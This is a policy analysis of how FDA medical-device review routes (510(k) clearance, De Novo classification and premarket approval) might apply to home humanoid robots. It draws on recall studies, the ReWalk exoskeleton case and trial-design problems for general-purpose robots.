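Two studies in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* looked beyond individual scandals. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. The researchers used software to extract the devices' predicates from public documents. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the newly cleared devices, or 11.4 percent, had had a Class I or Class II recall.

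Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. Only 0.8 percent of devices had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices that cited more predicates were also recalled somewhat more often, by about 1.3 points for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the number cited.

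More surprisingly, devices whose most recent predicate was older had a lower risk of recall, by about 0.8 points per standard deviation of predicate age. Critics often object to decades-old predicates, and in 2018 FDA proposed to publish a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. Everhart and colleagues' result suggests that very new predicates may deserve more suspicion, perhaps because their faults have had less time to appear. This concern would apply to humanoids, because all their predicates would be very new.

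In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) identified 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could find the predicates of 127, and 56 of those 127 devices (44 percent) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also found that devices that had used recalled products as predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall that matched controls had, with a confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

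Neither study shows that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. A device may inherit a design fault from its predicate, but some kinds of device are riskier than others, and because makers cite similar products, risky devices tend to have risky predicates. Matching only partly corrects for this. The 6.4 is a ratio, so the absolute risk can still be fairly small.

Eric Henry, an industry adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised other objections in an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*. He said that makers usually fix the problem behind a recall, and that the product is then safe to use as a predicate. He also said that many recalls are minor corrections, so only Class I recalls should cause concern. The first objection is weaker against Everhart and colleagues' finding, because those recalls were still ongoing. The second does not apply to Kadakia and colleagues, who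 counted only Class I recalls. Henry's stronger objection was that the studies don't explain how a predicate's recall relates to the later device.

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, found substantial equivalence "insufficient for demonstrating safety and efficacy", as Everhart and colleagues put it in a paper quoted by Schmitt. FDA has since drafted guidance recommending four practices for choosing a predicate, but the guidance leaves the legal standard unchanged.

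The best defence of 510(k) is that most cleared devices are never recalled. In *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, written for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel (2011) estimated that 92.6 percent of devices cleared between 2003 and 2009 were not recalled within five years. This is compatible with the institute's verdict, because a comparison can fail to prove that a device is safe even if most devices that pass it are safe.

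Maisel's figure is a limited defence, because a device that was never recalled may still have harmed people. The figure also doesn't show whether devices with full premarket approval do better. More important for robots, it comes from devices that mostly did closely resemble one already on the market, so it gives little reason to expect the same success when the products compared are only loosely alike.

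### Testing a home humanoid against three predicates

If Congress gave a robot regulator the same five-step test, a manufacturer applying to sell a two-legged humanoid that "helps around the house" might propose a robot vacuum cleaner, a factory arm or its own previous humanoid as the predicate. The table shows how each would probably fare.

| Decision | Robot vacuum | Factory arm | Previous humanoid |
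|---|---|---|---|
| Legally on the market? | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the law has let a first one in |
| Same intended use? | No: it cleans floors | No: it does set jobs in a workplace | Yes, if both labels are equally broad |
| Same technology? | No | No | Much the same, except for a retrained model |
| New kinds of safety question? | Yes: gripping, lifting, falling | Yes: falling, moving among children, choosing actions | The maker would argue not |
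| Likely result | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Equivalent, if the data are acceptable |

A maker could claim that a general-purpose robot has the same purpose as an older vacuum by defining that purpose as "household work". A reviewer who followed FDA's guidance should reject that claim, because lifting a pan of boiling water raises a safety issue that cleaning a carpet does not.

The maker could then narrow its label to vacuuming. That might get the humanoid past the second decision, but not the fourth, because the humanoid could fall on a toddler. Reviewers of the disc-shaped vacuum never had to consider that risk, since it is only a few inches high.

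A narrow label would also be hard to believe. FDA normally takes the intended use from the label, but it can clear a device with limitations if people are reasonably likely to use it for something else that could cause harm. Kim gives the example of software meant only to flag scans for urgent attention. The software must recognise signs of a stroke to do this, and doctors may come to rely on it for diagnosis. Similarly, a humanoid that can push a vacuum cleaner can probably also carry a kettle if its owner asks. The regulator could require a warning label or a software lock. A lock would be more convincing if the maker could show that it worked however the owner phrased the request.

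The factory arm and the humanoid raise some of the same safety questions, because both can crush or strike people. But FDA's guidance identifies changes in setting, such as from hospital to home, and in population, such as from adults to children, as likely to affect safety. Moving from a guarded work cell to a family kitchen changes both. The technology comparison also fails, because a factory arm can stop safely when its power is cut, while a walking humanoid can fall.

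Using the vacuum for the purpose and the arm for the technology would be a split predicate. A maker might instead cite a different machine for each chore. FDA allows something similar for a patient monitor that combines several measurements, if each measurement has a predicate and none interferes with the others. But household chores do interfere with each other when a humanoid does them all with the same hands and feet. It may handle a baby's bottle straight after raw chicken, or leave a wet floor on its way to help someone downstairs. Separate predicates would not cover these hazards between tasks, because machines such as dishwashers and washing machines each do only one chore.

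Makers will be tempted to compare a new humanoid with their previous one because doing so avoids most of these difficulties. If the first robot's label reads "household assistance", the second robot's label can too. Both might fall, drop things or misunderstand an instruction, so the maker can say that the new robot raises no new kind of question. The maker already has test results for the old robot. At FDA's current rates, it would also pay $28,653 for the comparison, instead of $191,020 for a new De Novo request.

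The comparison would still miss two things, the first of which is a change in what the robot does. The first model might fold laundry, the next carry plates, the third take hot pans from the oven, and the fourth help an elderly man out of the bath. Each step looks modest compared with the last, and "household assistance" covers all four tasks. Under FDA's guidance, a strict reviewer could treat helping someone out of the bath as a new intended use because the risk of injury is so much greater. But the reviewer would have to notice the change even though the label had stayed the same.

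The other is a change in the learned model, which can alter the robot's behaviour while the hardware stays the same. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four identical networks from different random starting points. Some learned features appeared reliably in all four networks, while others had no counterpart in the others. A reviewer who accepted matching hardware and network design as "same technology" would reach the end of the flowchart and find the robot substantially equivalent without needing performance data.

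FDA already accepts such comparisons for medical software. Kim counts 1,195 of 1,247 AI-enabled devices that were cleared through 510(k), often tracing back to devices that did not use AI. Kim overstates the case in calling 510(k) a route without testing requirements, since FDA says in its guidance that makers typically need performance data and that changed software may need testing on real patients. A robot regulator could adopt the guidance on changed software and treat every retrained model as different technology.

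Maisel's recall data give another reason for caution. A maker that modifies its own device can often use a shorter submission called a Special 510(k). These accounted for 34.2 percent of the recalled clearances and 22.3 percent of the others. This may be partly because one faulty part can lead to a recall of every version that contains it. That would itself be a danger for a family of humanoids running closely related models, because they could all share the same error.

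The first humanoid used as a predicate might not have to pass a review itself. When Congress created the device system in 1976, it allowed products already on sale to serve as predicates. If a robot law copied that rule, all later humanoids could be cleared through a chain of comparisons leading back to one that was on sale the day before the law took effect, even if no one outside the company had assessed it.

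A regulator could prevent this by accepting as predicates only robots that had passed their own review, and by refusing any with an unresolved serious recall. It could also list the permitted tasks and settings in the first authorisation, so that a robot authorised to fold towels could not be the predicate for one that helps people out of the bath. With those limits, comparison with a previous model might be a reasonable way to review small changes. The regulator would still need a different way to assess the first robot.

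## Reviewing a product that has nothing to be compared with

If a robot law copied the device system, the first general-purpose robot would automatically start in Class III, however harmless it was. Its maker could then ask for De Novo classification in Class I or II, or apply for premarket approval (PMA).

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 because PMA was an expensive way to deal with devices that were new but not especially dangerous. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) similarly says the current rules should spare the agency and industry the cost of PMA where lighter controls would be enough. Until 2012, a maker had to file a 510(k) and have it rejected before it could ask for De Novo classification. Makers can now apply directly, and use of the route has grown. Innolitics' *De Novo Requests for Diagnostic Devices* lists 3 De Novo devices for 2008 and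 47 for 2024, still far fewer than the 3,083 submissions it lists for 510(k) clearance in 2024.

### Getting a new kind of device into Class II

FDA first checks that the device is eligible. It can decline a request if it finds a predicate that the maker missed, if the risk is more than moderate, or if nobody can write special controls to address it. A humanoid maker could show fairly easily that no predicate exists, but would have much more trouble establishing the level of risk, because folding towels and lifting people could belong in different classes.

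The maker must then argue that the risks are under control. The federal rule (eCFR) requires the maker to list every probable risk to health that it knows about or reasonably should know about. For each risk, the maker gives a mitigation, such as a test or a warning, and cites the supporting pages of the submission. The maker of a humanoid might pair "falls onto a person" with joints that resist sudden collapse, and cite drop test results.

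This format works well when the maker can foresee most of what might go wrong. For a general-purpose robot, the list would grow with every chore and combination of chores. It would also have gaps, because the owner can ask for something the maker never considered.

If the maker recommends Class II, it also proposes the special controls. FDA declines the request if the controls are inadequate, if the probable benefits do not outweigh the probable risks, or if the data are insufficient to tell. The device then stays in Class III and off the market. The maker can collect more data and submit a new request, or apply for PMA.

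De Novo requests fail much more often than 510(k) submissions. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that five of the eight review offices granted 68 of the 140 De Novo requests from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 that had reached a decision by June 2026, or about 49 percent. The office for neurological and physical medicine devices, which would cover a walking aid, granted 15 of 34. The success rate for 510(k) submissions was about 86 percent in fiscal 2025, counting withdrawn and deleted submissions as failures, as the De Novo figures do.

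The agency aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. Including that time, the physical medicine office took an average of 258 days on requests from fiscal 2025.

When FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type, publishes the special controls for it and posts a summary of the evidence. Manufacturers that later use the device as a predicate have to meet the same special controls. Of 63 moderate-risk treatment devices that came through De Novo between 2011 and 2019, 32 became predicates for at least one later device. Sixteen were followed by a competitor's product, typically about a year after the original grant. Special controls written for the first humanoid robot would therefore also apply to competitors' robots that used it as a predicate.

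### The powered exoskeleton as a test case

The De Novo device most like a humanoid is probably the powered exoskeleton, a pair of motorised legs that straps onto a person who cannot walk. Like a humanoid, it is about the size of a person, runs on batteries and can fall over and hurt someone. The first was Argo Medical Technologies' ReWalk. Argo submitted its De Novo request in June 2013, and FDA granted it a year later.

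The wearer chooses a mode on a wrist controller and leans forward to make a leg swing. According to FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, people with lower spinal injuries could use the device with a trained companion beside them, while people with somewhat higher injuries could use it only in rehabilitation institutions. The label excluded sports and stairs and limited use to people 160 to 190 centimetres tall who weighed no more than 100 kilograms.

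Argo submitted modest clinical evidence from three studies, which had 38 participants in total and no comparison groups. Participants walked between 0 and 166 metres in six minutes. Several had bruises or skin injuries, but nobody fell. The largest study took place mostly on smooth tile, and only five of its participants had recorded walks on concrete or asphalt.

Argo also ran bench tests. It assumed that a user would stand up and sit down 20 times a day for five years, or 36,500 cycles, and doubled that for safety. Two devices each completed 73,000 cycles under a 100-kilogram load without structural failure. They sometimes got stuck, but FDA accepted instructions for freeing them as an adequate remedy.

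FDA accepted the trade-off partly because the benefit was so large. Few other technologies let a paralysed person stand up and walk, and that was worth some risk of a fall. A humanoid that loads a dishwasher for someone who could do it themselves offers much less benefit. A regulator that weighed benefits against risks the same way should tolerate less risk from it, unless the owner has a disability and depends on the help.

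The special controls appear in FDA's *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015). The table sets them beside a home humanoid.

| Special control for an exoskeleton | Would it carry over to a humanoid? |
|---|---|
| Tests of electrical, thermal, mechanical, battery and wireless safety, including interference | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Tests of durability, worst-case use, manual overrides, safeguards, sensors, motors, fire resistance, and water and dust protection | Yes, but the worst case differs from task to task |
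| Evidence that materials touching the patient are safe for the body | Yes, where the robot touches people; food contact would need its own rule |
| Software verification, validation and hazard analysis | Partly: it suits fixed safety software better than a learned model |
| Shape and materials that match the intended use | Only if the robot has a stated use |
| Clinical testing with the proposed supervision, terrain and obstacles | Only for named tasks and settings |
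| Training for the clinician, user and companion | For the owner, but not for visitors or small children |
| Labels giving instructions, warnings, the patient population and the study results | The format would, but the contents need a defined trial |

The hardware controls carry over to a humanoid because a lithium battery can catch fire whatever the machine is doing. Software is harder to review. The ReWalk has six modes, so there are at most 30 ways to switch between them, and a reviewer could test them all. Its software blocks dangerous switches, such as going straight from sitting to walking. A humanoid's learned model has no such list of modes. A reviewer could still examine a separate program that limits force and speed, but that would leave the model's choice of action largely unexamined.

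Training matters a great deal for the ReWalk. Users progress from supervised walking indoors to walking in the community, and their companions must pass a skills test. A humanoid's owner could take a similar course, but a neighbour's young child could not, so a home robot would need more protection built in.

One of the ReWalk's features might help with the fail-passive gap, the problem that a walking robot falls down without power. If the ReWalk loses power, the wearer's weight turns the motors backwards, and their resistance lets the wearer sink slowly into a sitting position. A regulator could require a humanoid's joints to slow its fall in a similar way. But the ReWalk's wearer also has crutches, and a humanoid that collapsed slowly could still trap someone underneath it.

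### What happened after the ReWalk went on sale

When FDA authorized the ReWalk, it required Argo to keep a registry, an ongoing record of users and what happened to them, to track injuries and check whether the training worked. The ReWalk was the only one of the 63 treatment devices for which FDA required a study after sale.

Argo had not started the study by the deadline, 15 months after the order. Brennan (2016), in *FDA Warns Wearable Exoskeleton Manufacturer Over Post-Market Surveillance Failures*, reported that Argo submitted two deficient study plans and that FDA then tried for more than six weeks to arrange a call. FDA sent Argo a warning letter in September 2015. Argo's chief executive told Brennan that the company had replied within 15 business days and was working with FDA on a new format for the study.

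Staffing was part of the problem. In May 2016 the company, by then called ReWalk Robotics, disclosed that at its initial public offering it had too few staff to comply with the special controls. The O&P EDGE (2016), a trade magazine, reported this in its coverage of a lawsuit over the offering. A robot start-up could easily face the same problem. If a regulator considered such a study essential, it could require the maker to enrol the first users before allowing general sale.

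Special controls can also address the right hazard without eliminating it. FDA had required battery testing, yet ReWalk later issued a recall after two complaints that a battery pack had caught fire while charging, according to FDA. FDA's *TPLC*, a database that follows each device type over its life, lists 17 adverse-event reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, including six coded as bone fractures. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these reports without knowing how much people used the devices, but they show that the absence of falls in 38 participants did not reveal every risk.

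Saha's *Powered Exoskeletons Regulatory Background* lists two competitors, Ekso Bionics' suit and Parker Hannifin's Indego, as the next devices to get clearance. Ekso had believed its suit was a low-risk device that needed no review, according to Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Says it Will Regulate Robotic Exoskeletons*. FDA disagreed and told it to file a 510(k). Both makers had to satisfy the special controls, including clinical testing, which made the comparison with a predicate stricter than in an ordinary 510(k), for which FDA often accepts laboratory tests alone.

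The device type has since expanded to include suits that work differently. In December 2023 FDA cleared a suit from the French company Wandercraft that balances by itself, using 12 powered joint movements, according to Innolitics. The ReWalk needed crutches for stability, so software in the Wandercraft suit does part of a job that the wearer's arms used to do. FDA limited the suit to rehabilitation in clinical settings, which reduces the danger. Even so, controls written for the first humanoid robot should state which later changes need new evidence, such as a change from wheels to legs or from a remote operator to a learned model.

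### How premarket approval works

With PMA, the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most of the evidence comes from a pivotal trial, the main clinical study, which usually follows smaller ones showing that the device works well enough to test properly. The investigators write down in advance who may take part, what they will measure and what result would count as success. The main measure, such as survival after a year, is called the primary endpoint. If the device poses a significant risk, the maker needs FDA's permission to start the trial.

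FDA also looks at manufacturing, because a trial of 200 carefully built units is of little use if the next 20,000 are different. The application describes how and where the maker builds the device, and inspectors normally visit the factory before approval. For a humanoid, they would have to examine how the maker produces the learned model as well as the motors. They would want to know where the training data came from, how engineers decide that a new version is ready, and whether the version on sale is the one tested in the trial.

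FDA can ask an advisory panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public, but the panel's advice does not bind the agency. Panels are uncommon. FDA reports that it filed 282 applications for review from fiscal 2023 to June 2026, covering both new devices and major changes to approved ones, and that only 8 were on the timetable for panel review. The first humanoid would be a stronger candidate for a panel than most because it would raise questions no reviewer had faced before.

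An approval usually comes with conditions. FDA can restrict who may use or prescribe the device, and require warnings and regular reports. It can also order a post-approval study, for example to follow trial patients for several more years. If the maker ignores the conditions, FDA can start proceedings to withdraw the approval. This gives the agency more power over the maker than it has after an ordinary clearance, although it still has to notice the violation and be willing to act.

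FDA issued "not approvable" decisions on 14 of the 73 applications from fiscal 2023, and on 9 of the 65 it had decided from fiscal 2024. These decisions are not necessarily final, because a maker can often fix the problems and continue.

### How strong the trials are in practice

The strongest trials randomly assign patients to the new device or an alternative, so that the two groups are alike apart from the treatment. They are also blinded where possible, meaning that patients, or the people judging the results, do not know who got which treatment. Without these safeguards, a device can look better than it is because healthier patients got it or because people expected it to work.

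Many approved devices have lacked randomised, blinded trials. Dubin and colleagues cite an analysis by Dhruva and colleagues, which found that only 27 percent of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised and only 14 percent were blinded. The analysis covered 123 studies of 78 high-risk devices approved between 2000 and 2007, according to the think tank CEPR, a harsh critic of FDA. About 65 percent of the approvals rested on a single study.

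There are some good reasons for a weaker design. Surgeons cannot be blinded to what they implant, and it may be unethical to give a patient a fake operation. But these reasons do not explain why so few studies had randomised groups, since investigators can randomise patients even when everyone knows which treatment each patient received. The figures are also old and cover only one medical specialty. Dubin and colleagues cite similar concerns about orthopaedic devices.

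More recent figures cover the 63 moderate-risk De Novo treatment devices from 2011 to 2019, of which 51 had at least one pivotal trial. Of the 54 pivotal trials, 57 percent were randomised and 43 percent were blinded. These rates are much higher than the cardiovascular ones, but the devices and years differ too much for a fair comparison of the two routes.

Even so, 17 of the 54 trials missed at least one of their primary effectiveness endpoints, and FDA granted the devices anyway. In some cases the trial had met another primary endpoint. In others, the agency relied on analyses that investigators had chosen after seeing the data, or on the device being safer than the drugs it would replace. That flexibility is sometimes sensible, but it means a robot law could require a trial and still allow a robot that failed it onto the market, unless the law specifies what happens after a failure.

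The De Novo trials were small, too, with a median of about 112 patients. For non-implanted devices, the median follow-up for effectiveness was one month. A trial of that size in people's homes would probably show whether a humanoid often drops plates, but it could easily miss a rare fall onto a child.

### What approval costs in money and time

The current PMA fee of $636,732 is 10 percent higher than the previous year's, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The trial and the years of work before it usually cost far more than the fee.

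FDA aims to reach a decision within 180 days, or 320 if it calls a panel, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. It nearly always meets that goal, and most delays come from the waiting. Applications from fiscal 2024 without a panel took an average of 320 days in total, including 149 spent waiting for the maker. The slowest took 591 days. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep the overall goal at 285 calendar days, according to MedTech Dive.

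BTIG's average of about 599 days differs from these times partly because a few very slow cases raised it, and partly because BTIG counted only original devices that had won approval. FDA's figures also include major changes to existing devices, and they measure time only until the agency's decision under its performance goals, which can be a "not approvable" letter. BTIG's figure is more useful to a maker planning its finances, because the maker cannot sell its device until it is approved.

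Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of each new type spent 34 percent longer in FDA's approval process than the devices that followed it, a difference of about 7.2 months. By Stern's rough estimate, that delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they are least able to bear the cost of delay.

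The most useful finding for a robot regulator is that approval times fell substantially once FDA had published objective guidelines for the device type, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. This suggests that reviewers were slow partly because they had not yet worked out what to ask for. A regulator could do much of that work before the first humanoid application arrives, by publishing test methods for stopping distance, grip failure and falls. However, the evidence comes from devices with one medical purpose, and good guidelines for a machine with hundreds of uses would be harder to write.

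Companies also benefit from waiting if they can rely on the first maker's evidence. De Novo reduces this advantage when the special controls require each later maker to run its own clinical tests, as they do for exoskeletons. This is fairer to the first maker, and safer, but it costs more than letting later makers rely on the original trial.

### Designing a trial for a general-purpose robot

A pivotal trial has to name its users, tasks, endpoint and comparator (what the device is compared with). The table lists these for the ReWalk and for two hypothetical trials, one of a humanoid with a single demanding job and one of a humanoid sold to help around the house.

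| | ReWalk studies | Humanoid that helps people out of the bath | Humanoid that "helps around the house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with certain spinal injuries | Older adults who need help with bathing | Everyone in the home, including visitors |
| Tasks | Standing and walking | Getting out of the bath | Whatever the owner asks for |
| Endpoint | Distance in six minutes; time over ten metres | Injuries per 1,000 baths | No obvious single measure |
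| Comparator | None | A human carer or a mechanical bath lift | Different for every chore |

The bath trial would be difficult but possible. Investigators could randomly assign people to the robot or to a bath lift, count the falls, and have doctors judge the injuries without knowing which machine was involved. A good result would be evidence that the robot was safe for that job, in bathrooms like those in the trial.

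A trial of general household help could borrow a design from medicine. Investigators would give robots to half of the households immediately and to the other half after six months, then compare all injuries in the two groups. They would not need to choose a comparator for each chore. The comparison would also reflect injuries that the robot prevented, such as a fall by an elderly owner who would otherwise have climbed on a chair to reach a shelf.

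But the result would depend on what people asked the robot to do. Suppose a robot hurts someone once in every 100,000 loads of laundry and once in every 1,000 baths. If the households in the trial asked for 99 loads of laundry for every bath, the robot would cause about one injury in 50,000 jobs. In a home where half the jobs were baths, the same robot would cause about one in 2,000, or 25 times as many. The investigators could report the risk of each task separately, but only for tasks that came up often enough to measure, and owners would keep inventing new ones.

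Consent is also a problem. Everyone who wore a ReWalk in the studies had agreed to take part, but a humanoid can injure someone who hasn't, such as a visiting grandchild or a plumber. Investigators could ask households to keep the robot switched off when visitors come, but then the trial wouldn't test how it behaves around them, which is one of the things a regulator most needs to know.

Finally, the robot has to stay the same while investigators test it. If the maker retrained the model three months into a six-month trial, the injury data would cover two different versions. The investigators could insist on freezing the model. But at the recent pace of PMA reviews, the frozen version would be well over a year old by the time it reached customers, and the maker would almost certainly have a newer one it wanted to sell instead.

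## Using recall records to judge whether stricter review works

Premarket approval (PMA) could keep a humanoid off the market for a year or more longer than clearance would. The delay is worthwhile only if the stricter review prevents harm. Recalls are the obvious evidence, since FDA publishes them and its databases show which route each device took. But researchers have used these records to argue both that clearance has the worse recall problem and that PMA does. Much of the disagreement comes from dividing the recalls by different numbers of devices.

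### Why most recalled devices came through clearance

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71 percent) had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 percent) through PMA, and 8 without any FDA review. The researchers concluded that the review process needed reform.

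A later study of heart and blood vessel devices, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices*, found the same percentage. Of 157 devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, 112 had come through clearance. Only 30 of the 157 had been clinically tested before sale.

According to Dubin and colleagues, Day and colleagues (2016) found that cleared devices were 11.5 times as likely as approved ones to be recalled, and Somberg and colleagues (2014) found that cleared devices were twice as likely to have a high-risk recall.

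The 71 percent figure is useful to FDA because it shows that most serious recalls involve cleared devices. But it doesn't show that clearance is riskier than approval, since far more devices are cleared than approved.

A study of foot and ankle implants shows how easily recall counts can mislead. MedTech Dive reported that 158 of 161 devices recalled between 2007 and 2017 had come through clearance and only one through PMA, with the route of the other two unknown. The researchers took this as further support for the idea that PMA products are less likely to be recalled, according to *Study says FDA’s ‘fast-track’ approval process may put patients in danger* in Becker's ASC Review. But in Dubin and colleagues' data, 99.6 percent of all new orthopaedic devices came through clearance. If the route made no difference, about 160 of the 161 recalled devices should have been cleared ones, which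 is close to the 158 the study found.

### Counting the devices without recalls

Dubin and colleagues took all the devices that FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and checked which had a recall by the end of 2019. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts, except for the nine-year risks, which they estimated separately.

| | 510(k) clearance | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| New devices | 28,246 | 310 |
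| Devices with any recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Recalled devices as a share of that route's devices | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Risk of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Risk of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Cleared devices make up 97 percent of recalled devices because they make up 99 percent of all devices. Their recall rate is less than half that of approved devices.

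The same arithmetic applies to Zuckerman and colleagues' result. If both routes had the same rate of serious recalls, and the mix of devices was similar to what Dubin and colleagues found, about 99 percent of serious recalls would have involved cleared devices. The actual share was 71 percent, so approved devices were heavily over-represented. This is only a rough check, because the recalls Zuckerman and colleagues studied involved products from many years.

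Dubin and colleagues also accounted for time on the market, since faults have had longer to appear in a device sold since 2008 than in one sold since 2017. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly devices in the two groups have their first recall. The ratio for approved devices against cleared ones was 2.74 for any recall (95 percent confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 for Class I recalls (4.39 to 12.13). They rejected the hypothesis they had set out to test, that cleared devices had the higher risk.

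### What counts as one device

Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and estimated their risk of a Class I recall at 0.45 percent. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten years and estimated the risk at about 6 percent. Dubin's group left out supplements and suspects that Somberg and Day both included them.

The recall rate depends heavily on how devices are counted. A rate of 0.45 percent among 6,000 devices means that about 27 had a Class I recall. If the true number of separate products was closer to 300, the same 27 would give a rate of about 9 percent.

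Leaving supplements out of the device count follows FDA's practice, but it too can skew the comparison. A maker that significantly changes a cleared device needs a new 510(k), and Dubin and colleagues count the result as a new device. A maker that changes an approved device files a supplement, and FDA lists any resulting recall under the original approval. Studies cited by Dubin and colleagues found medians of between 6.5 and 50 supplements per device. One approved product can therefore collect recalls from dozens of changes, while a cleared product with the same history would count as many devices. Dubin and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the difference between the routes, but counting every supplement as a device would probably distort it more, since some supplements change only a label.

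Robot regulators would face this problem almost immediately. A humanoid whose maker has updated its model 40 times could count as one robot or as 41, and its recall rate would depend mostly on which count was used.

### Why the higher rate doesn't condemn strict review

FDA sends the riskiest devices to PMA, so they would probably have more recalls than elastic bandages or powered wheelchairs however they were reviewed. The hazard ratios therefore don't show that PMA makes devices more dangerous. Dubin and colleagues adjusted their hazard ratio of 2.74 for medical specialty, but that is a crude adjustment, since blood pressure cuffs and implanted heart valves are both cardiovascular devices.

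Recall rates also vary widely among cleared devices. In Dubin and colleagues' data, 16.1 percent of cleared radiology devices were recalled, but only 2.6 percent of physical medicine devices were. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found a rate of 6.2 percent for plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, compared with 11.4 percent for all other cleared devices. *Risk of Recall for Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices Over 10 Years* estimated a ten-year recall risk of about 24 percent for cleared hip and knee implants. That is not far below the nine-year risk for PMA devices, which went through stricter review.

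Heart devices strongly affect the overall comparison. They were 115 of the 310 approved devices, 38 of the 84 approved devices with any recall, and 11 of the 16 with a Class I recall. In orthopaedics, approved devices were recalled less often than cleared ones, 1 of 24 (4 percent) compared with 578 of 5,375 (11 percent). Twenty-four devices are too few to prove anything about orthopaedic PMA, but the different result is a reason not to attribute the overall 2.74 to the review itself.

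FDA also watches approved devices more closely than cleared ones. Among the heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, it had required post-approval studies for about half of the PMA devices and postmarket surveillance for none of the cleared ones. Companies that have to look for faults will find more of them, so part of the higher recall rate for PMA devices may reflect better detection.

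A regulator of robots needs to know how often the same humanoid would hurt people after a full review and after a light one. Dubin and colleagues' study doesn't measure this, because it compares different devices. It does refute the claim that recall shares prove clearance is more dangerous, and it shows that devices with premarket approval can still be recalled.

### Recalls among devices that all passed PMA

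In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) avoided the difference between routes by studying only PMA devices. They asked whether anything about a device or its evidence at approval was associated with a later recall.

*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 devices approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2 percent) had been subject to a serious recall. Only 20 (10.4 percent) had been subject to a Class I recall, FDA's top category, so "serious" includes other recalls too. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the median follow-up in the pivotal trials was six to nine months.

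Mooghali and colleagues point out that many problems appeared only once devices were in use in larger groups of patients. Extending the trials to three years might have revealed parts that wear out slowly, but it would not have made up for the smaller number of patients.

Few features separated the recalled devices from the others. Serious recalls were more common among devices that support or sustain life (46.7 percent, against 30.1 percent for the rest) and among those for which FDA had required a post-approval study (40.0 percent, against 22.6 percent). FDA presumably asks for a study when it is already worried about a device, and the study then makes it more likely that somebody notices a fault.

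A third of the devices whose pivotal study had a single group of patients and no controls later had a Class I recall, compared with 6.3 percent of devices tested against a control group studied at the same time. This is some evidence for requiring better trials, but it rests on only 20 devices with Class I recalls, divided among three types of study. FDA may also accept uncontrolled studies for the devices that are hardest to test, and those devices could be riskier whatever the study design.

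Mooghali and colleagues concluded that premarket evaluation alone is a limited guide to safety after sale, so surveillance is essential. That seems right, though their results also suggest that better premarket testing might help. According to Craven, 71.7 percent of the recalls had premarket causes and 10.6 percent had postmarket causes. Design or selection problems were the most common reason, at 37.2 percent, followed by problems controlling the manufacturing process, at 18.6 percent. Many of the faults were apparently present before sale, so more thorough tests might have found some of them. A regulator would learn more by examining a humanoid's joints, software and production line than by checking only whether its trial was well designed.

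### Devices approved first in Europe

A better way to judge strict review is to compare similar products under different rules, which was possible with medical devices in Europe and the United States in the 2000s. According to Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, US rules for high-risk devices required evidence of safety and effectiveness, while European Union rules required only safety.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27 percent) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent) had been the subject of a safety alert or recall.

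After the researchers adjusted for time, therapeutic area, regulatory pathway, company size and other factors, the devices approved first in Europe still had 2.9 times the hazard of an alert or recall (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide, so the size of the difference is unclear, but its direction favours stricter review.

The main weakness is that companies chose where to apply first. A maker with thin evidence had a good reason to start in Europe, and its device might have done badly under any rules. The European group also included 103 devices that never gained US approval during the study. FDA might have refused some of them, as stricter review is meant to do, and the makers of others may never have applied. Hwang and colleagues included a separate term for these devices in their model, which helps, but a statistical adjustment can't fully correct for what a company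 privately knows about its product.

Hwang and colleagues also found that companies had published the pivotal trial results for only 37 of 75 major innovations, so doctors often couldn't check for themselves whether a new device deserved its approval. A household choosing a humanoid would be in a worse position, since it could see how well the robot folds towels but not how often it falls over.

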